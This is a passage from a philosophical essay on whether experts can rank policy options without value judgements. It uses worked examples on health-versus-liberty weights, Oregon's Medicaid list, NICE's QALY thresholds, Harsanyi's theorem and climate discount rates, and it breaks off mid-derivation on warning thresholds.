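Chang agrees that the small-improvement argument does not by itself rule out vagueness, but thinks that hard choices differ from vague ones. If two people cannot agree whether a man is bald, they can stipulate that he is, and there is nothing left to find out. If they stipulate that law is the better career, the person who has to choose will still want to know how the careers compare. This seems right about how such choices feel, but a defender of vagueness might reply that people feel this way whenever a lot depends on where they draw a vague line.

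Which of Raz, Chang and Broome is right may not matter much for what experts can settle. If Raz is right, an adviser who knows everything about two options may have no reason to recommend one over the other. If Chang is right, the adviser can report that the options are on a par, and people may then commit themselves to either. If Broome is right, somebody has to decide how to draw the line before there is an answer to report.

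### Weighing health against liberty

A simple example shows where incomparable options could come from. Suppose that a government has two plans for an epidemic, and its analysts score each plan out of ten for health and for liberty. Plan A is strict and scores 8 for health and 3 for liberty, or (8, 3). Plan B is looser and scores (4, 8). To combine the scores, the analysts need a weight *w* between 0 and 1, which says how much health counts. Liberty gets the rest:

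overall score = *w* × health + (1 − *w*) × liberty

Plan A then scores 8*w* + 3(1 − *w*), or 3 + 5*w*, and plan B scores 4*w* + 8(1 − *w*), or 8 − 4*w*. Plan A scores higher when *w* is above 5/9, or about 0.56.

Suppose now that reasonable people could choose any weight from 0.4 to 0.7. A wins at some of these weights and B wins at others, so neither plan is better at all of them. They are not equally good either, since they tie at only one weight. If the analysts make plan A slightly healthier, so that A+ scores (8.1, 3), the weight at which the plans tie moves from about 0.56 to about 0.55, and the disagreement remains.

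| Weight on health | A (8, 3) | A+ (8.1, 3) | B (4, 8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 5.0 | 5.04 | 6.4 |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 5.55 | 6.0 |
| 0.6 | 6.0 | 6.06 | 5.6 |
| 0.7 | 6.5 | 6.57 | 5.2 |

This is the pattern in the small-improvement argument. A+ is better than A at every weight, but not better than B at every weight. No improvement in health alone would change that. With a weight of 0.4 on health, a plan that scored 3 for liberty and a perfect 10 for health would total 5.8, which is less than B's 6.4.

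A government can remove the disagreement by fixing *w*, but it would then be making the value choice that people were arguing about. Epidemiologists could discover that plan A deserves 7 for health instead of 8, and lawyers could show that it restricts less than people thought, but neither finding would settle how much liberty to give up for a point of health. The weights people have in mind are a fact that a survey could measure, but the government would still have to decide whether the average answer should count.

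The choice of weights is also easy to hide. Suppose the analysts weight health and liberty equally, so that B wins by 6.0 to 5.5. Someone then rescores health out of twenty, which looks like a change of units. The plans become (16, 3) and (8, 8), and A now wins by 9.5 to 8, still with equal weights. Doubling the health scores had the same effect as doubling the weight on health. Even adding the scores involves a judgement, because it assumes that a point of liberty is worth the same to people who have plenty of it as to people who have almost none.

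Experts can still help by telling the government that the answer depends on whether *w* is above or below 0.56. Politicians who would never agree on an exact weight may then still agree on the plan. Experts can also look for other plans. A plan that scored (7, 7) would get 7 overall whatever the weight, and would beat both A and B at every weight from 0.4 to 0.7.

### When one value always comes first

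As long as both weights are above zero, the formula allows a big enough gain in health to make up for a loss of liberty. Some people reject such trade-offs and give one value strict priority, as Rawls did with basic rights. Suppose a government puts health first and compares plans on liberty only when they are exactly equal on health. Its ranking is complete, because any two plans that differ will differ on health or liberty. But the economist Gérard Debreu showed in 1954 that numbers cannot represent this ranking if health and liberty can vary continuously.

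To prove this, let each value take any level from 0 to 10, and suppose that some function *u* gives every option a number, with higher numbers for better options.

1. At any health level *h*, the option (*h*, 10) is better than (*h*, 0), so *u* gives it a higher number. There is a gap between the two numbers, and every gap between two numbers contains a fraction. Pick one fraction from the gap for each *h*.
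2. At any higher health level *k*, even (*k*, 0) is better than (*h*, 10). The gap for *k* therefore lies entirely above the gap for *h*, and the two gaps contain different fractions.
3. So each health level has a fraction of its own. But there are more levels between 0 and 10 than there are fractions, as Georg Cantor proved in the nineteenth century. No such function can exist.

Debreu's result shows that a society could rank every option without a single numerical measure. So if a society agrees on the sort of fixed order that Mill allowed for, experts can apply it without a common scale by comparing options on health first and liberty second.

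In practice, analysts measure health to a limited number of decimal places. If they score both values to one decimal place, they can multiply the health score by 1,000 and add the liberty score, and the totals will put every plan in the right order. The practical problem with strict priority is that the more precisely analysts measure health, the fewer exact ties there will be, so liberty will almost never affect the decision. A would beat B even if A scored 4.1 for health and 0 for liberty.

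### Rankings with gaps

A society that cannot agree on a weight or a priority may still be able to rank some of its options. Economists represent such an incomplete ranking with a set of utility functions instead of one. A *utility function* assigns each option a number, and one option counts as at least as good as another only if every function in the set assigns it at least as high a number. The epidemic example has one function for each weight from 0.4 to 0.7. All of them assign A+ a higher number than A, but some assign A a higher number than B and others do the reverse, so A and B are not ranked against each other.

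Any consistent ranking, with or without gaps, can be represented in this way. For each option, take the function that gives 1 to everything at least as good as that option and 0 to everything else. If X is at least as good as Y, X gets a 1 wherever Y does. If it is not, the function for Y gives 1 to Y and 0 to X. This works even for strict priority, which no single function can represent. Since the method works for every consistent ranking, it cannot explain why a ranking has gaps. Raz could say that no comparison holds between options on which the functions disagree. For Rabinowicz, each function would stand for a set of preferences that reason permits, and for Broome, one way of making "better" precise.

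Gaps can lead a decision-maker to a worse option over time. Suppose the government starts with A+, switches to B because a new minister favours a weight of 0.5, and then switches to A under another minister who favours 0.7. Each switch is reasonable on some permitted weight, but A is worse than A+ on every weight. The government can avoid this by choosing a weight and keeping to it. Broome thinks that a person may change her mind as long as she disowns her earlier choice, and Chang thinks that when we commit to one of two options on a par, we create new reasons to stay with it.

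The philosopher Caspar Hare poses a related puzzle about risk. Suppose a coin toss will decide the outcome of whichever of two policies is chosen. The first policy gives a slightly improved A if the coin lands heads and a slightly improved B if it lands tails. The second gives plain B on heads and plain A on tails. The first policy seems obviously better, since it is certain to bring an improved outcome and the second is certain not to. But it is hard to say what makes it better, because the outcomes of the two policies are incomparable whichever way the coin lands. The set of utility functions supports choosing the first policy, which has the higher average on every function in the set. An adviser can therefore sometimes recommend a policy even when she cannot rank its possible results.

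### Oregon's list of treatments

In the late 1980s the US state of Oregon tried to put nearly all of medicine on one scale. It wanted to extend Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, to more residents, and pay for this by dropping the treatments that did least good for the money. A commission of doctors, lay members, a nurse and a social worker began ranking treatments in 1989.

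The commission's first method was to divide the cost of each treatment by the health it produced. It measured health with an early form of the *quality-adjusted life year*, or QALY, which combines length and quality of life. One year in full health counts as 1 QALY, and so do two years at half of full quality. Treatments with a low cost per unit of health went to the top of the list.

The commissioners, doctors and non-doctors alike, thought the resulting list was wrong. *A Brief History of Health Services Prioritization in Oregon* (2007) reports that cheap and effective treatments for minor conditions, such as crooked teeth from thumb-sucking, ranked above moderately expensive treatments for very serious ones. Surgery for appendicitis and for ectopic pregnancy, both of which can kill, ranked about level with dental caps. The Los Angeles Times (1990) reported that, under this list, Oregon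 would leave dislocated elbows out of joint and most AIDS patients untreated.

Invented figures show how this can happen without any error of arithmetic. If a dental cap costs $40 and improves someone's quality of life by a tenth for four years, it produces 0.4 QALYs at $100 each. If an operation costs $4,000 and gives a dying patient 40 healthy years, it also costs $100 per QALY. The two treatments tie. A hundred caps would indeed produce as much health as one operation, but many people think that saving the life should come first. (Whether many small benefits can outweigh one large benefit to somebody else is partly a question about weighing different people's welfare.)

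Some experts blamed what had gone wrong on poor data and technical flaws in the formula, which better research might have corrected. David Hadorn, a physician who had advised the commission, argued in 1991 that better data would not have been enough. People feel a strong duty to save an identifiable person whose life is in danger, which ethicists call the rule of rescue, and cost per QALY does not reflect this duty. The two explanations are compatible, but the invented example supports Hadorn, because the objectionable tie occurs even though the data are perfect.

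The commission then changed its method. It held public hearings, ordered a telephone survey and drew on community meetings. The Oregon Health Services Commission's *Prioritization of Health Services* (1991) describes three steps. The commissioners first ranked broad categories of treatment, from those that prevent death and lead to full recovery down to those that bring little or no improvement. Within each category they ranked treatments by net benefit. Finally they moved individual treatments up or down where they judged the ranking wrong. The new list had 709 entries, and the Los Angeles Times (1991) reported that legislators had voted to pay for the first 587.

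Oregon's final list was a common scale only in a thin sense. Every treatment on it had a rank from 1 to 709, but the commissioners had set those ranks by using their judgement about many values, not by deriving them from a single value. Their judgements remained open to challenge. The federal government rejected the plan in 1992, saying that its quality-of-life ratings undervalued the lives of disabled people. The Oregon Health Authority's *Prioritization Methodology* describes a new ranking of categories, in use since 2008, that gives more weight to prevention and to managing chronic disease.

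### How England adjusts the QALY

England still uses cost per QALY, but with adjustments. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) decides which new medicines the National Health Service has to fund. Its preferred questionnaire asks people about their mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain, and anxiety or depression. NICE converts the answers into one number based on how members of the public value different states of health. These values vary between countries, so the same answers can produce different numbers in France and England.

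NICE's manual for its committees (2022, last updated in March 2026) also lets them give a QALY more weight when patients are severely ill. Suppose that people of a certain age can expect 20 more QALYs, and that patients with some disease can expect only 2 with current treatment. They lose 18 QALYs, or 90 per cent of their expected health. A loss of 85 to 95 per cent gives each QALY a weight of 1.2, and an absolute loss of 18 or more gives it 1.7. Committees use the higher weight, which here is 1.7. This goes some way towards meeting Hadorn's objection. NICE says such adjustments cover factors that the QALY cannot include, as well as value judgements.

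The adjustment can change a decision. Suppose a medicine for this disease costs an extra £50,000 per patient and gives each patient one extra QALY. If the health service could otherwise buy a QALY for £35,000, the same money would produce about 1.43 QALYs for other patients, so buying the medicine reduces the nation's total health by about 0.43 QALYs per patient treated. With the severity weight, the gain counts as 1.7 QALYs, about 0.27 more than the other patients lose. NICE openly accepts that its committees may recommend a medicine that lowers total health, on the ground that there is a moral case for valuing some patients' gains more.

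Committees also need to know how much money a QALY is worth. Since April 2026 NICE's standard range has been £25,000 to £35,000 per QALY, up from £20,000 to £30,000. In principle this is partly a factual matter, because money spent on a new medicine can't be spent on other treatments, and researchers can try to estimate how much health those would have produced. NICE says it lacks the information to calculate a precise limit this way. The government decided to raise the range, and ABPI, the drug industry's trade association, says in *Benchmarking the UK's cost-effectiveness threshold* (2026) that ministers announced the increase as part of a trade deal with the United States. NICE thinks an elected government should decide how much to spend on health.

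Below £25,000 per QALY, a NICE committee normally recommends a medicine if it trusts the estimate. Above that figure, it has to discuss how uncertain the estimate is, whether the medicine has benefits that the QALY misses, and how it would affect health inequalities. Above £35,000, it needs an increasingly strong case. NICE treats neither figure as a cut-off, so for a medicine that costs £30,000 per QALY, the calculation narrows the disagreement but the committee still has to use its judgement.

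## Turning an agreed objective into a ranking of options

Members of a society with only one objective and a reliable way of measuring it may still rank the options differently. They may be using one word for several aims, or they may never have decided how to share the good between people or how much its timing matters. More evidence about the options would not remove these disagreements.

### Ends that match only in words

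In the sixteenth century, Francis I of France and the Holy Roman Emperor Charles V both wanted Milan. In *The Critique of Practical Reason* (1788), Immanuel Kant repeats a pledge attributed to Francis: "What my brother Charles wishes that I wish also". The pledge is ironic because they could not both have the city.

Like the two bidders for one house, the kings had *parallel* ends rather than a *common* one, because they wanted different outcomes. The difference becomes clear when we describe each person's aim without "I" or "my". Francis wanted Francis to rule Milan, and Charles wanted Charles to rule it, so no adviser could have found a policy that achieved both aims.

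Kant told the story to criticise people who thought the desire for happiness could be a universal moral law because everybody has it. Everyone wants happiness, but each person wants his own, and one person's happiness fits with another's only by accident. Kant's notion of technical questions was much like Berlin's. If a man wants bread, he has to work out how to build a mill, and Kant thought statements about how to do this should be called technical because they only describe how to produce an effect. So he could have agreed with Berlin about what experts do, while denying that a universal wish for happiness gives them one effect to produce.

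He went further and argued that even if everyone agreed about what pleased them and how to get it, their agreement would be a coincidence and could not support a moral law. Experts can still work with such an agreement for as long as it lasts, because their work does not require a moral law.

Parallel ends, where each person wants the same kind of thing for themselves, need not conflict. Each resident of a riverside town might care only about their own house, and one flood wall might protect every house. Engineers could then plan the wall as if the residents had a common end. But if a higher wall turned out to push water towards the houses downstream, the residents would start to disagree about its height, even though each still cared only about their own house.

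Mill seems to move from parallel ends to a common one in a single sentence of *Utilitarianism*, where he says that each person's happiness is good for that person and that the general happiness is therefore good for everybody taken together. This does not show that any particular person wants the general happiness. Greaves also points out, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* (2017), that Mill does not explicitly say the general happiness is a sum. Bentham did tell legislators to add up happiness, but gave no reason for doing so.

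### Sharing welfare between people

Ann and Ben are the only two people in a hypothetical society, and both sincerely want it to have as much welfare as possible. They can choose among three policies. We assume that a unit of welfare means the same for each of them and that nobody disputes the forecasts of the policies' effects.

| Policy | Ann | Ben | Total | Worst-off person | Sum of square roots |
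|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 2 | 12 | 2 | 4.58 |
| Y | 6 | 5 | 11 | 5 | 4.69 |
| Z | 9 | 4 | 13 | 4 | 5.00 |

Utilitarians add up welfare, so they prefer X to Y. People who follow the *maximin* rule, which philosophers associate with Rawls, look only at the worst-off person and prefer Y. *Prioritarians* think that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. One way to express this is to add up the square roots of people's welfare. Raising somebody from 2 to 3 then adds about 0.32 to the sum, while raising somebody from 9 to 10 adds about 0.16. By this rule, Y is better than X.

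If policy Z becomes available, the people who preferred Y no longer agree. Z has the highest total and the highest sum of square roots, but the maximin rule still ranks Y first. Prioritarians can also disagree among themselves about how much priority to give the worse-off. Taking a square root means raising a number to the power of 0.5. With a power of 0.7, which gives the worse-off slightly less priority, X beats Y by 6.64 to 6.59. No further fact about Ann and Ben would settle which power to use.

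People who try to choose impartially can still disagree about X and Y. The economist John Harsanyi proposed that we rank policies as we would if we had an equal chance of turning out to be anyone in the society. Someone in that position would expect an average of 6 from X and 5.5 from Y, and so would choose X. Rawls also imagined people choosing without knowing who they would be, but he thought they would choose by maximin, which selects Y. He and Harsanyi disagreed about how such a chooser should treat risk.

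Governments also have to pick a number for this. The Green Book, the UK Treasury's manual for appraising public spending, uses *welfare weights*, which count a pound for more when it goes to someone poorer. In *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, an independent review that the Treasury commissioned, Freeman and Groom (2026) recommend 1.25 for how strongly these weights favour the poor, and consider anything from 1 to 1.5 plausible. At 1.25, a pound to someone with half the average income counts about 2.4 times as much as a pound to someone with an average income. At 1, it counts twice as much. Suppose one scheme would bring £1 million to a district with half the average income, and another would bring £2.2 million to an average district. The poorer district's scheme ranks higher at 1.25 but lower at 1, even though both settings are within the plausible range.

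### What Harsanyi's theorem leaves open

In 1955 Harsanyi tried to supply the reason for adding that Bentham had left out. Kenneth Arrow had recently shown that no way of combining people's rankings alone can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. Harsanyi used more information, namely how people's interests rank *risky* prospects. His aggregation theorem has three assumptions:

1. For each person, the ranking of prospects from better to worse obeys expected utility theory. This means that we can assign utilities to outcomes so that the better prospect is always the one with the higher average utility once we allow for probabilities.
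2. The ranking of prospects as better or worse *overall* obeys the same theory.
3. If one prospect is at least as good as another for everybody, it is at least as good overall. If it is also better for somebody, it is better overall. (Economists call this a Pareto condition.)

From these assumptions it follows that overall value is a weighted sum of individual utilities. For two people,

overall value = *a* × Ann's utility + *b* × Ben's utility,

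where both weights are above zero. The reason is roughly this. By the third assumption, overall value depends only on how good a prospect is for each person. If we toss a fair coin between two prospects, Ann's utility for the coin toss is the average of her two utilities, and so is Ben's. By the second assumption, overall value must be the average of its two values as well. Apart from adding a constant, which affects no ranking, only a weighted sum always turns averages into averages in this way.

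For example, suppose Ann and Ben can either have a utility of 5.5 each for certain, or toss a coin that gives one of them 10 and the other 2. The toss gives each an expected utility of 6, so it is the better prospect for both. But a prioritarian who adds the square roots of the final utilities gets 4.58 however the coin lands, and 4.69 for the certain outcome. She would have to reject the toss even though both Ann and Ben expect to gain from it, which the theorem's third assumption forbids.

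She might reply that the assumption is wrong, because the coin toss is certain to leave somebody with only 2. The second assumption also has critics, including the economist Peter Diamond. If Ann and Ben have an equal claim to one kidney, giving it to Ann seems as good as giving it to Ben. Expected utility theory then implies that tossing a coin for it is exactly as good as giving it to Ann, but many people think the coin toss is better because it is fairer.

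The three assumptions do not determine the weights. Ann's utilities represent only how prospects compare for her, so we can double them all without changing anything we know about her. As with the health scores in the epidemic example, this has the same effect as doubling her weight, *a*. With the utilities in the table, X scores 10*a* + 2*b* and Y scores 6*a* + 5*b*, so Y is better whenever *b* is more than a third larger than *a*. To justify equal weights, we need a way to compare Ann's welfare with Ben's, and we must also assume that their welfare counts equally. Greaves accepts this criticism and agrees that Harsanyi proved at most *weighted* utilitarianism.

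The economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark raised a different objection, that utilities may not measure welfare at all. Suppose a guaranteed welfare of 4 is exactly as good for Ann as a coin toss between 0 and 16. Her utility for 4 must then lie halfway between her utilities for 0 and 16, so we could assign utilities of 0, 2 and 4 to welfare levels of 0, 4 and 16. These utilities are the square roots of her welfare. If the same is true of Ben, then adding up their utilities, even with equal weights, means adding up the square roots of their welfare. Y would then beat X, and Harsanyi's theorem would support the prioritarian instead of the utilitarian.

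Harsanyi answered that someone who ranks policies by a sum of utilities but refuses to call those utilities welfare is only "carefully disguising the fact that we are utilitarians". Greaves thinks this reply missed Sen's point, but that the point does not defeat Harsanyi's argument. She argues, tentatively, that before decision theory the word "well-being" did not refer to one definite quantity, so there was no independent scale for Harsanyi's utilities to match or fail to match. On her view, Harsanyi proposed a way to make the word precise and then showed what followed. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) answer Sen differently, by adding assumptions to the theorem so that they can interpret its conclusion as utilitarian. In *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, Weymark (2005) grants that Broome and another philosopher, Mathias Risse, found a feature of expected utility theory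 that he and Sen had overlooked, but he does not accept their defence of Harsanyi.

Greaves may well be right that the dispute is about words. If so, people who agree to maximise total well-being have not fully agreed on an objective, because different precise definitions of "well-being" can produce different rankings of the same policies.

### Discounting harms to later generations

When the benefits of a policy come decades after its costs, analysts convert both into *present values*, the amounts they would be worth today. The *discount rate* is the yearly rate at which value shrinks as a cost or benefit moves further into the future. Many governments set it with a formula named after Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge mathematician and economist who published the theory behind it in 1928:

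discount rate = δ + η × *g*

The first term, δ, is *pure time preference*, the rate at which we discount people's welfare just because it comes later. The second term accounts for the fact that people may be richer in future, and an extra dollar usually does less for a rich person than for a poor one. In this term, *g* is the growth rate of consumption per person, and η measures how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls as people get richer. To someone who consumes twice as much, a dollar is worth half as much if η is 1 and a quarter as much if η is 2.

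The best-known dispute about these numbers followed a 2006 review of climate change led by the British economist Nicholas Stern for the UK government. The American economist William Nordhaus objected to Stern's low discount rate. With the parameters usually given for each man, the present value of a $1 million harm in 100 years is as follows.

| | δ | η | *g* | Discount rate | Present value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
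| Stern | 0.1% | 1 | 1.3% | 1.4% | $247,000 |
| Nordhaus | 1.5% | 2 | 2% | 5.5% | $4,100 |

The last column is $1 million multiplied by *e*^(−*rt*), where *r* is the discount rate and *t* is 100 years. (Discounting once a year instead of continuously gives about $249,000 and $4,700.) *Discounting disentangled* (Drupp, Freeman and colleagues, 2018) attributes to Nordhaus a long-term rate of 4.5 per cent, which his parameters produce if growth slows to 1.5 per cent. The present value is then about $11,000, still less than a twentieth of Stern's figure.

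Stern and Nordhaus could have settled part of their disagreement with evidence, because *g* is a forecast. But even if Stern accepted Nordhaus's forecast of 2 per cent, his discount rate would rise to only 2.1 per cent, and the harm would have a present value of about $122,000, still 30 times Nordhaus's figure. The remaining difference comes entirely from δ and η.

Differences like this affect policy. When the first Trump administration estimated the damage from a ton of carbon dioxide, it raised the discount rate from 3 to 7 per cent, and the estimate fell by a factor of seven.

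### Whether the parameters are values or market facts

Stern treated δ and η as ethical choices. On this approach, a person's welfare counts the same whenever she is born, so δ should be zero apart from a small allowance for the chance that humanity dies out. Ramsey called discounting for time alone "ethically indefensible", a phrase quoted in *Philosophers and Economists Can Agree on the Intergenerational Discount Rate*, by Nesje, Drupp and colleagues. A philosopher in their survey disagreed, saying that we may, and sometimes should, care more about people who are nearer and dearer to us. Another worry is that if δ is zero and enough generations come after us, a tiny gain to each of them could outweigh almost any sacrifice by people alive now.

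A higher value of the other parameter, η, gives more weight to the poor. If growth continues, people alive today will be poorer than their descendants, so an egalitarian who raises η discounts the future more heavily.

Nordhaus wanted the parameters to fit the returns people actually earn on their savings. He accused Stern of taking the position of a planner for the whole world and "stoking the dying embers of the British Empire". His side has a strong argument from *opportunity cost*, the value of what the same money could do elsewhere. If investments return 5.5 per cent a year, then $4,100 invested today grows to about $1 million in a century. No ethical theory seems to justify spending $100,000 now to prevent a $1 million harm a century from now, because doing so would deprive our descendants of about $24 million.

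The argument depends on somebody investing the $100,000 and leaving it untouched for a century. If people would otherwise spend it on themselves, their descendants suffer the harm and have no fund to compensate them. Market rates also reflect the choices of people alive today, mostly about their own lifetimes, and people not yet born have no part in setting those rates. A government that adopts market rates is making a value judgement that the preferences of living savers should count.

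It also has to decide which market to look at. UK government bonds that protect investors against inflation yielded about 2 per cent in June 2026, according to Freeman and Groom. Harberger and Jenkins (2026), in *Musings On The Social Discount Rate*, instead use the productivity of capital and get an average of around 8 per cent for advanced countries. The $1 million harm has a present value of about $135,000 at 2 per cent and $335 at 8 per cent. Economists can explain much of the gap between the two rates by risk, since government bonds are much safer than most investments, but they still need to say which return is the right comparison for a project that protects people in a hundred years.

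### What surveys of experts have found

In 2001 the economist Martin Weitzman reported asking more than 2,000 economists what discount rate to use for climate change. Their answers ranged from −3 to 27 per cent, and he did not ask for their reasons. Drupp and colleagues asked for reasons in a 2014 survey of economists who had published on discounting. They received 197 responses, 185 of them with numbers. The median recommendation was 2 per cent, and more than three-quarters of the economists found that rate acceptable. But the economists disagreed about pure time preference, where the most common answer was zero, the mean 1.1 per cent and the highest 8 per cent. About 80 per cent thought that both ethical questions and market returns should influence the rate. Those who put all the weight on market returns tended to recommend a rate about 2 percentage points higher than those who put it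 all on ethics.

For *Philosophers and economists agree on climate policy paths but for different reasons* (2023), Nesje and colleagues put the same questions to philosophers. Only 15 of the 29 who replied gave any numbers, so the comparison is rather fragile, but their mean recommendation was 2.27 per cent, the same as the economists'. All but one of those who gave an acceptable range included 2 per cent in it. The philosophers favoured lower pure time preference, with a median of zero against the economists' 0.5 per cent, and many rejected the utilitarian framework behind the formula.

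People who agree on a discount rate for different reasons may disagree when the facts change. Suppose one adviser sets δ at 2 per cent and η at 0, and another sets δ at 0 and η at 1. If both expect growth of 2 per cent, both recommend a discount rate of 2 per cent. If they then learn that growth will stop, the first still recommends 2 per cent and the second recommends zero. The first would value the $1 million harm at $135,000, and the second would value it at $1 million.

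Freeman and Groom ran the newest survey, of academics and others, in January and February 2026. They advertised it on social media, through professional bodies and by email, so the respondents are not a random sample of experts. Most wanted the UK to keep a discount rate based on welfare instead of switching to market returns, and they strongly supported lower rates for more distant effects. Many expected growth to fall from 1.5 to 1 per cent over the next century.

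Freeman and Groom recommend a δ of 0.5 per cent, an η of 1.25 and growth of 1.5 per cent, then subtract half a percentage point for possible economic disasters, which gives 1.875 per cent. They compare this figure with bond yields, the survey and other countries' practice, and settle on 2 per cent, to which they add 1 percentage point for the risk of an ordinary project. This is a sensible way to find a rate that many informed people can accept, but the result is not a measurement of how much the future matters, because many of those people were reporting their values as well as their knowledge.

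### A test for whether an objective is precise enough

These examples suggest that an objective is precise enough for experts to apply only if two competent people with the same facts *must* rank the options alike. "As much welfare as possible" fails this test for policies X and Y, because two people can know everything about Ann and Ben and still choose differently. "The highest total welfare" passes, as long as everybody accepts the same scale for measuring welfare. The case of the two advisers who both recommended 2 per cent fails, because their agreement depended on a growth forecast and not on a shared objective.

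The town that wants safer roads can use the test to improve its instructions. If it asks for "as few deaths as possible over ten years", it no longer has to weigh deaths against injuries, but the objective can still fail the test when forecasts are uncertain. Suppose rebuilding one junction is certain to save 5 lives, while rebuilding another has an even chance of saving 11 or none. One engineer may choose the second junction because it saves 5.5 lives on average, and another may choose the first because it is sure to save some. If the town asks for the lowest *expected* number of deaths, both have to choose the second.

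An objective only needs to be precise enough to choose among the options people actually have. If Ann and Ben find a fourth policy that gives them 11 and 6, it beats X, Y and Z by every rule in the table, so they can adopt it without agreeing on a rule.

When an objective is too vague to rank the options, an institution can fix the missing numbers. Freeman and Groom want the Green Book to state a single discount rate for each level of risk and time horizon, and to stop asking analysts to repeat very long-term calculations with δ set to zero. Two officials would then have to discount the same project in the same way, but only because the Treasury had chosen the numbers, and people who agreed that future generations matter might not accept that choice. Similarly, a resident of the town who voted for safer roads may object to minimizing expected deaths once she sees that it means gambling on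 the second junction.

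## Separating the choice of means from further value judgements

The town can now instruct its engineers to keep the expected number of road deaths over the next ten years as low as possible. On Berlin's view, this settles every question of value and leaves only technical ones. But the engineers still have to choose between cameras, barriers and speed limits, and residents who want fewer deaths may also have views about those measures.

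### What scientists can tell someone who has an end

The German sociologist Max Weber gave a classic account of how far scientists can help with practical decisions in *Objectivity of Social Science and Social Policy* (1904). Scientists can tell someone who already has an end which means are likely to achieve it, or that none will. They can predict the side effects of each means, and so what other things he values he would have to give up for the end. They can also show him which general ideals lie behind his aim and whether those ideals are consistent. But Weber wrote that "an empirical science cannot tell anyone what he should do", and he left it to the person choosing to weigh the end against what would be lost.

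Weber therefore accepted the distinction that Berlin relies on, but he did not think it turned much of politics into a technical matter. He granted that on many practical matters, such as poor relief and factory inspection, everyone seems to agree on the goal and to argue only about the means. But he thought this agreement was often an illusion, and he expected people to dispute the goals openly on larger questions of social policy. He also did not think scientists could avoid the dispute by recommending a compromise, because the middle course is no more scientific than the extremes.

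In *Science as a Vocation*, Weber describes a harder case, in which the only means that would work is one a person believes he must reject. A teacher can point out to this person that he must choose between the end and the means, but can't choose for him. Weber says technicians face similar choices, except that the end is usually given to them.

### Means that are wrong or valuable in themselves

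Suppose drivers slow down when they think a child has recently died on the road. A council could tie flowers to a lamp post, with a photograph of a child who never existed. This might save more lives per pound than a new crossing. Even if the residents all accepted that forecast and wanted fewer deaths, many would still object to the trick.

Some residents would object even if they were sure that nobody would ever discover the truth. So an official could not fully answer them by settling the technical question of whether people might find out, ignore real warnings and die in greater numbers. Heather Douglas similarly argues in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* that experiments on people who have not consented are unethical because of what they do to the subjects, not because the results might mislead someone.

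Coercion causes the same difficulty. *Expertise, Policy-making and Democracy* (Christensen, Holst and Molander, 2022) describes how experts responded to mass demonstrations during the coronavirus pandemic. Epidemiologists thought governments should have prohibited the demonstrations because they could spread the virus widely. Legal experts stressed the right to free expression, and some political scientists saw the protests as an important way for citizens to take part in politics. These experts could all have accepted the same estimate of how many people would catch the disease and still disagreed about a ban.

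Kleinig points out in *Means* that a means can also be worth something apart from what it achieves. A village could pay a firm to build a playground, or the residents could build it themselves over several weekends. Some of them may care about having made it together. An adviser who compared only the costs and the finished playgrounds would leave that out.

A defender of Berlin can say that honesty, liberty and working together are further ends, so these people never had one shared objective. This is partly right, but some moral limits do not work like ends. Suppose that one lie by the council would prevent five similar lies by other officials. If the town's end were to have as few lies as possible, the council should lie. Many people who object to official lying would say that it still should not. They want the council itself to be honest, and no weight on the total number of lies would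 express that.

The town could instead express its objection to deception as a rule. Engineers would first discard any plan that involved deception and then pick the most effective plan left. They could do this without making value judgements of their own as long as it was clear what counted as deception, but it might not be. A crossing painted so that its stripes seem to float above the road also works by giving drivers a false impression, and residents who had all voted against deception might disagree about whether their vote ruled it out.

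### Ends that change as people look for means

The American philosopher John Dewey (1859–1952) thought people often work out what they want while looking for ways to get it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dewey's Moral Philosophy* gives the example of a woman who likes ice cream but discovers that it gives her stomach aches, because she cannot digest lactose. She could give it up, take pills with it or look for a lactose-free kind. She imagines each option, decides that pills would be a nuisance, and settles on the lactose-free kind, so what she wants has changed. On Dewey's view, her new aim is provisional, like a scientific hypothesis, and she tests it by acting on it and seeing whether she values the results.

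Something similar could happen to the town. The engineers propose railings along both sides of the high street, which would prevent nearly all accidents there. The residents see the drawings and realise they don't want this, because by "safer roads" they meant roads that children could cross. A street can also have no deaths because parents have stopped letting their children near it. The residents might have sincerely agreed to the original instruction to the engineers, and noticed the problem with it only when they saw the drawings.

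Some critics think Dewey confused a goal with a plan for reaching it. Perhaps the woman wanted a pleasant dessert without a stomach ache all along, and only her plan changed. This criticism is hard to test because one can redescribe almost any change of mind this way afterwards. Even if it is correct, she could not have stated her real goal beforehand. An adviser who took her at her word and looked for the cheapest way to keep eating ordinary ice cream would have sent her to buy the pills.

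Henry Richardson (2020), in *Truth and Ends in Dewey's Pragmatism*, argues that Dewey struggled for most of his career with the role of *final ends*, things people want for their own sake, and never found a satisfactory answer. Final ends are awkward for Dewey because, if we revise every aim in light of its consequences, we still need some way to judge those consequences. The woman could reconsider her taste in ice cream because she still took it for granted that stomach aches are bad. Richardson is known for the idea that people can reason about their ends by making them more specific. The town's residents would be doing this if they replaced "safer roads" with "roads that a ten-year-old can cross alone". They would be changing their end rather than finding a better means to the old one, and measuring traffic could not settle whether they should make that change.

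### How sure an adviser has to be

The objections so far concern what people want, but another begins with what scientists believe. In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, the philosopher Richard Rudner (1953) argued that evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so scientists have to decide when the evidence is strong enough to accept it. How strong it must be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We should want to be very sure before accepting that a drug does not contain a lethal dose of poison, but need not be so sure that a batch of belt buckles is free from defects. Rudner thought the point applied to science in general. He wondered what probability the Manhattan Project's physicists had required for the hypothesis that the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had consciously considered the question.

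A simple calculation shows how advice depends on how bad each mistake would be. Suppose that a town's tap water may be contaminated, with probability *p*, and an adviser must decide whether to tell people to boil it. Let *F* be how much worse a false alarm is than correctly giving no warning, and let *M* be how much worse failing to warn of real contamination is than warning of it.

1. If she issues a warning, it is a mistake only if the water is clean. The expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *F*.
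2. If she stays silent, it is a mistake only if the water is contaminated. The expected cost is *p* × *M*.
3. A warning is therefore better when *p* × *M* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *F*. Rearranging this gives the rule:

warn when *p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

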